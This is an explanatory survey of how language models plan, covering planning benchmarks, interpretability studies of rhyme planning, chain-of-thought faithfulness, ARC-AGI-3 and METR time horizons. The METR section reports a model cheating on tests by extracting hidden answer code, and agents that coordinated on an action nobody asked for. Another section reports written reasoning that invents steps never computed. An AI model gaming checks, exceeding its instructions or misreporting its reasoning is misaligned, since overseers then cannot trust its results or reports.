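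The planners also need far less computing power. They ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, and the model may not find a plan even when one exists. Gemini failed on 115 of the ordinary problems, and a user without a way to check its plans would not know which ones to trust.

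These results contradict the strongest version of the early criticism, because some language models can now produce long, valid plans for new problems without a search program, even when the familiar names are removed. The comparison doesn't include later models such as GPT-5.4, which other researchers have tested on everyday planning tasks.

### Losing count in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, a target at the other and one box between them. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, did well in short corridors but became unreliable once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

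Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to counting errors. The models received the corridor as a row of characters and had to give exactly the right number of moves. A model that miscounted 2% of squares would get through a corridor of 30 squares about 55% of the time and one of 100 squares about 13% of the time. Some models also repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

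The researchers then let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor to a classical planner and use the planner's solution. This helped only slightly, because the model often gave the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different problem from the one intended.

A corridor with no choices barely tests a model's ability to choose between courses of action, and Monti and colleagues treat it mainly as a sanity check. But it does show that a model can misread the situation and so fail before it starts planning. Corrêa and colleagues' Sokoban problems avoid this difficulty because the formal description lists the squares and their connections. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of these 45 problems, some with many boxes.

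### Schedules with many requirements

Most people who ask a language model for a plan want something like a staff rota or a delivery route, and they describe it in ordinary language. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 467 such tasks, each with a checklist of requirements. The tasks need no tools, and the prompt contains all the necessary information.

| Model | Plans meeting every requirement | Requirements met on average |
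|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 63.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% | 74.0% |

A plan can satisfy nearly every requirement and still be useless, for example if it assigns one nurse to two wards at once. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 40% on tasks with 15 or more checklist items. About two-thirds of its classified failures were wrong calculations or assignments, and another 15% were omitted requirements.

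Another language model, gpt-oss-120B, graded the answers against the checklists. It could make mistakes that a formal validator would not, so the percentages are less certain than those from the competition problems.

Zhao and colleagues also used these tasks to study whether reinforcement learning improves planning. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on only 300 problems, most of which had a clearly defined best solution. On TravelPlanner, a separate trip-planning benchmark, the share of plans that met every requirement rose from 28.9% to 46.9%. Earlier training on about 1,000 problems with looser goals had brought no clear gains, perhaps because partly correct plans earned too much reward.

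### Two separate planning abilities

A single score can also hide an uneven mix of skills. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, examined this in July 2026 with 1,040 questions about planning problems. They tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and looked for the smallest number of underlying abilities that would explain which questions each model got right. Two abilities fitted the answers best:

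- **Operational reasoning** concerns single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it changes. In the three-block problem, a model needs it to see that the hand can't pick up A while C is on top.
- **Structural enumeration** concerns everything that could happen, such as which facts can never become true or which must become true in every successful plan. Every solution to the three-block problem, for instance, has to include a moment when A is clear.

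In the best-fitting model, the chance of a correct answer is a product:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a language model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulty for each, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. A model with a 95% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other has only a 9.5% chance overall, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

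Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but hardly changed structural enumeration. Huang and colleagues then gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete, correct list of the reachable states. Its accuracy on reachability questions rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When they instead asked it to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem incorrectly or listed the wrong states.

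A model needs only one working route to solve a planning problem, but to show that no plan exists it has to rule out every route or find a general reason why they all fail. This difference may help explain why o1-preview solved nearly all the short Blocksworld problems but recognised few of the impossible ones. Corrêa and colleagues counted the valid plans each system found, so we can't tell from their totals whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 can recognise impossible problems. Huang and colleagues' study doesn't settle this either, because their largest models had 27 billion parameters and they did not test proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

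## Rhyming couplets and planning inside language models

A validator can check a plan only if the model writes it down. A language model may also plan words it has not yet written, and such a plan exists only in the network's internal activity. Researchers have looked for these plans mainly in rhyming couplets, because the first line determines the sound the second has to end on.

### How a next-token predictor can prepare later words

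A language model produces one token at a time and does about the same amount of computation for each. Kambhampati's group has argued that a system working in constant time per token can't do principled reasoning by itself. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) accept that this argument also applies to hidden planning, but think simpler, heuristic planning is still plausible.

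A transformer's attention heads carry information forward, so the computation at one token can also help predict later tokens. Pre-training can therefore reinforce a calculation that doesn't improve predictions until several words later.

Researchers distinguish two parts of such planning:

- **Forward planning:** the network represents a future word early, and this representation causes the word to appear later.
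- **Backward planning:** the same representation shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give examples of the difference between forward and backward planning. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". If an internal representation of "accountant" makes it write "an", it has planned backward by one word. A model that already represents "Austin" when it reaches "The capital of Texas" may be planning forward, but it would write "is" next for any city.

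### Rabbit, habit and green

The best-known experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They used the copy to trace which features activate which others, then tested their explanations by changing activity inside the original model.

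In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then pick a word that rhymed.

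When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too. The original line contains "like" because the "rabbit" features support a comparison, and the new line drops it. When the researchers inserted a feature for "green" from another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change at any other token did not affect the last word.

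Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, Claude originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence of both forward and backward planning in those poems. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their copy of the network missed some features. The experiment also doesn't show everything that Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both available as endings, but the experiment doesn't show that the network predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results.

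### The same test on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release the network. Maar and colleagues developed a simpler method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged a model's internal activity over many first lines for each rhyme and took the difference between the two averages. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line.

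Steering usually changed the rhyme. Without steering, for example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing last word. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". If the model had written the second line to lead to a rhyme, it should find a rhyming word more often than chance even without seeing the first line. All 23 models found one more often than chance. In a separate test with questions, steering a model towards "whale" instead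 of "elephant" also made it write "a" more often and "an" less often.

Hanna and Ameisen got a less favourable result from the Qwen-3 family. On the accountant task, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. It did worse when the researchers switched off its features for the planned word, so it was working backward from that word, but only to the word just before it.

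In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models planned forward. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while without steering the models rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the model finish them while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines had different words, but those words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better.

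The model's internal activity suggests why. Partway through the second line, features that signal an approaching line end become active, and the model then retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Anthropic's team had expected Claude to improvise in much this way. In a minority of couplets, the model had features that prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, but they reached different conclusions partly because they used different tests. A line passes Maar and colleagues' test if it makes its own rhyme easier to guess than it would be by chance, and a hint in the last two or three words might be enough. Hanna and Ameisen required the line to suit a new rhyme better than the line it replaced did.

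### Why a readable rhyme may have no effect

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with interventions on the same couplets, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to predict the second line's last word from activity at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. In all three families, the largest models held clearly more information about the rhyme at the line break than at the next token. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

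They then copied activity from one run into another. For example, the model would continue from a line ending in "fright", but with one token's activity copied from a version ending in "fear". If that token controls the rhyme, the second line should rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activity in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the first line's last word | Replaced at the line break |
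|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, as Claude had. Around layer 30, control of the rhyme passes from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. The test used just five pairs of first lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 67% and 2% is too large for that to matter much. (Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.)

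An intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds, so the two can disagree. The line break comes right after the rhyme word, and attention can copy the word's sound to it. A probe will find that copy even if no later step uses it. Qwen3-32B apparently gets the sound from the rhyme word itself, so changing the copy has no effect. Hanna and Ameisen make a similar point with a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task requires no planning.

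Interventions can mislead too. Gemma-3-27B still planned well when Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to just the rhyme word or just the line break, and failed only when they blocked both. Blocking one route can therefore make it look unimportant because the other takes over. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that activity inserted from outside might have effects that the model's own activity at the same token does not.

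The 1% figure for Qwen3-32B does not rule out planning either. Ma and Rui measured whether the last word changed, not whether the earlier words prepared for it. A model that attends to "fright" at every step could still choose words that lead to "night" without storing a plan at the line break.

### Planning without reward

Results from Claude can't establish where this ability comes from, because its training went beyond next-token prediction. The open models are better evidence because Maar and colleagues also tested base versions of nearly all of them, which were pre-trained but not instruction-tuned, and found signs of planning there too. Learning to predict text can therefore produce some planning without reward, though the instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher.

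Next-token training produces only modest planning. The plans cover a line of verse or the choice of an article, while the network that learned Sokoban from reward plans much longer sequences. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-token training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. ALVINN's recordings had the same gap, since they never showed the van recovering from an error. A model trained with reward on its own output has to continue from its earlier words, so it may learn to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen offer this as a hypothesis, which they did not test.

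*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps a model can plan without writing them down. The task uses a map with several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model receives the connections and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first stop on the way there. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the route internally.

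| Model | Longest route with better-than-chance results |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples only, with its written reasoning turned off | 7 steps |

The models seem to be limited by their ability to discover the method. Models trained on five-step routes could solve routes of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six-step routes never did better than guessing. Other researchers have taught small transformers to plan at least 15 steps internally by training them on a mix of short and long routes. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the steps, the models solved 20-step routes, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

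### Whether the written reasoning is the plan

Writing helps a model a great deal on a problem with many steps, because it can build on each step it has written. That is a good reason to regard a reasoning model's text as part of its planning.

Kambhampati objects to treating such text as thought. A model learns to write text that resembles the steps a person would write out, but the resemblance doesn't show that the text means the same thing to the model as it does to a reader. Extra tokens might improve answers even if the reasoning they appear to contain didn't produce those answers.

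A model's written reasoning sometimes clearly misdescribes its computation. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that a small Qwen model, when given a hint, mostly wrote steps that, by the paper's measure, made no difference to its answer.

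To test the text's influence directly, Jia and Mu took problems that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, put an error into one written step, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue.

| Problems | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

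The model nearly always reached the right answer on easy problems despite the inserted error, but on hard ones the error often carried through to the answer. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. Changed numbers rarely misled the model in school maths, but misled it 64.5% of the time in the harder set's multi-step arithmetic. The misled continuations also repeated more of the inserted wording than the others did. This counts against the strongest form of Kambhampati's objection, because the content of the text, and not just its length, affected the answer in those cases.

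Even when a model's written reasoning affects its answer, some of that reasoning may come after the model has settled on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how probable each answer was after every written step. The model often settled on its answer in a single step, well before it stopped reasoning, and the remaining steps did not change the probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a later cut-off, about 80 to 85% of the way through the reasoning, on two tasks.

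A step with no measurable effect may still be useful. If a model checks its answer and finds no error, the answer stays the same, but the check could have caught one. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes a similar problem with removing steps one at a time: a model with two sound routes to an answer can lose either and still reach it, so both look decorative. Jia and Mu's school-maths result has the same weakness, since a model that ignores a planted error may have worked out the correct step again. Inserted errors led to fewer wrong answers in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 than in Gemma, which Jia and Mu attribute to a learned habit of checking.

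## ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games that, unlike Blocksworld and the planning competition problems, come without written rules or a stated goal. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best language model scored 0.50% at release. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with different software around it, and people disagreed about which score described the model.

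### How the games work

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and a language model receives it as text. Each turn, the player picks one of the actions the game offers: at most five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

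The public game tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player isn't told this. The player has to press keys to learn which object it controls, where that object can go, and how the patrols move, since a route that is clear now may be blocked a few turns later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played the game in a setup where it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for combat and one for the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what the game showed. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 finished it.

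Checking predictions is useful because a player can pass a level with a wrong theory. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* describes a run in which Claude Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 steps while believing that a click teleported its character. It failed the next level, which required matching shapes precisely. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble acting on them decisively.

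Every model originally received the prompt "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," which doesn't explain what winning involves. The first level is deliberately easy so that the player soon sees an example of success. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. The paper calls working out what winning involves "goal-setting" and describes it as a cornerstone of autonomy. "Goal inference" would be more accurate, because the designers set the winning condition and the player only has to discover it. The player does choose its own intermediate goals, such as finding out what an unfamiliar object does.

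### Scoring against first-time players

ARC Prize ran a six-game preview in 2025. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winning entry completed 18 levels, using reinforcement learning to train a small network to predict which actions would change the screen. The top two entries both explored as many actions as they could to try to reach a win. The preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game.

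The full benchmark penalises this kind of trial and error. If $h$ is the human baseline for a level and $a$ is the number of actions the agent took to finish it, the level's score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, but its formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132%. Thinking and tool use don't count as actions.

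Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count more. Suppose a game has six levels and the agent finishes the first three, matching the baseline on the first and third but taking twice as many actions on the second. Its score is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 1)/21 \approx 21\%$. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here $6/21$ or about 29%, so speed on early levels can't make up for unfinished ones. The final score is the average over all games.

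To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. About ten people played each game, all for the first time. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this in April 2026 because a single lucky run could set the baseline. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the new rule.

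ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. By its count, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, on the 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games, so a score of 100% is well above an average person's result.

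### Scores from March to September 2026

Official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games. ARC Prize keeps these games off the internet but has to send them to the companies whose models it tests.

| Tested | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |

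The test conditions changed slightly between models. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize now explicitly invites the model in the prompt to write notes for its next turn, and it did not retest earlier models because of the cost. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, so the model's best score might be higher, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

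Astra's notes contain explicit plans. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. The action counts suggest that Astra's written plans guided what it did. In its run at the highest reasoning setting with OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That would be very hard on unfamiliar levels without predicting what the actions would do.

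Scores may have risen because companies trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. If Opus 5 was trained this way, its planning would still be real but less general than its score suggests.

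The grid format may also have caused some of the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games, cleared every level of all five text versions. The public games are easier, and the text versions couldn't reproduce all of the spatial logic, but the result still suggests that reading and tracking a large grid caused much of the difficulty.

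### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In July, OpenAI argued that ARC Prize's harness had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 screens at one character per cell.

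OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old context instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games.

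Chollet replied that it is fair to use general-purpose settings available to every developer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. When Astra was ready in September, ARC Prize tested it with two setups. The Standard harness carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
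|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helps a lot in the Standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier reasoning spends much of its effort working out the same things again. The odd drop from "none" to "low" may have a similar cause, because a model without private reasoning has to work in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

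ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% as the comparable score because it was achieved with the same minimal interface that every company's model gets. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The right comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement. But the same interface may not handicap all models equally, since OpenAI trains its models to rely on private reasoning from earlier turns.

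Neither harness contains a search program, a plan checker or a strategy for the games, whereas people wrote the search in AlphaGo. The adapter only preserves and condenses the record of play and the model's reasoning. Astra therefore forms the plans in both setups, but a plan can guide its later moves only if it remembers the plan. The 99.9% score measures the model together with the adapter's memory, while the 62.7% score measures the model with only the notes it thinks to write.

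Other harnesses contribute much more. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can also organise planning and provide tools. A team at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. In a version of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with the Duke harness, but in bp35 it scored 0% with or without it. Some of the problem-solving in tr87 evidently came from the harness's designers, and their work didn't carry over to every game. Astra's maze programs in tu93 are a mixed case, because a harness let Astra run code but Astra wrote the planners itself.

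By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness but has GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Some other models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which worked examples show the rule, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

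### Short, closed games

People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes, so a high score is weak evidence of ability to do work that lasts for hours or days. The games are also deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), and every level has a definite end. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market has neither advantage. The player also doesn't have to decide whether the game is worth playing.

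Astra learns the rules of each game during play and stores them in its context and notes. Its network does not change during or between games.

The action count also excludes the cost of computing. Astra learned from fewer actions than most people needed, but its run at the maximum setting in the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

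### Whether the result shows general intelligence

TNW reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% result. In its launch post, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, who called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It accepts that Astra surpassed the human baseline for action efficiency and calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

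ARC Prize had earlier written that people could declare AGI once a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Astra matched human learning efficiency in one narrow kind of game, which is much less than matching it in general. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve. That accusation doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because ARC Prize ran both versions itself and published every setting. TNW makes the more specific objection that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model, but it acknowledges that any developer can turn on the same features.

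## Software and research tasks that last hours or days

People typically finished an ARC-AGI-3 game in about eight minutes, but a programmer can spend a week on a single fault and has to remember what failed days earlier. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, measures how well language-model agents handle longer work. It estimates that the software tasks the best models can handle grew from about four minutes of skilled human work in 2023 to about a working week in November 2026. Tasks appear to be much shorter in OpenAI's and Google's records of their own agents, and people at OpenAI intervened in many of the long runs that succeeded.

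### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which the model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.
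2. The model attempts each task six times in a harness that gives it tools, and an automatic check scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of them, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies without changing what it does, takes a person about eight hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

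If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ (beta) sets how steeply success falls with length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on this curve for a model of late 2025. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These points imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so the same curve gives the model a 28% chance on a 24-hour task.

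In the other direction, the curve reaches 99% success at tasks of about seven seconds, though this figure is extrapolated rather than measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Still, the extrapolation shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all.

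The horizon measures a task's difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A task must be a single piece of work, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what has already failed. Such tasks test planning better than a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves does.

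### From four minutes to a working week

The first four rows below use estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee, and those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, so the rows are not exactly comparable.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
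|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the January data, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

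The intervals widen because METR ran short of tasks that the models fail. METR needs some tasks that are too hard for a model to place it on the curve, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just 5 and estimated the rest. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or less could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the table is a poor guide to how much better the newer model is. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

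Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The 50% horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) if METR counts attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

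The lowest figure is probably the most useful to an employer, because an agent that passes the check without doing the work has not done the job. It may understate what the model can do, since METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents being tested went further and worked together on a course of action nobody had asked for. METR examined this in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

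In November, METR published a new version of the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The main result, which Faisal (2026) attributes to The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

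### Tidy tasks and judgement

A METR task comes with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that this makes the measure nearly useless for predicting how AI will affect real jobs. The tasks involve no other agents, seldom carry a penalty for mistakes and rarely require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that the people whose completion times the measure uses are a small and unrepresentative group.

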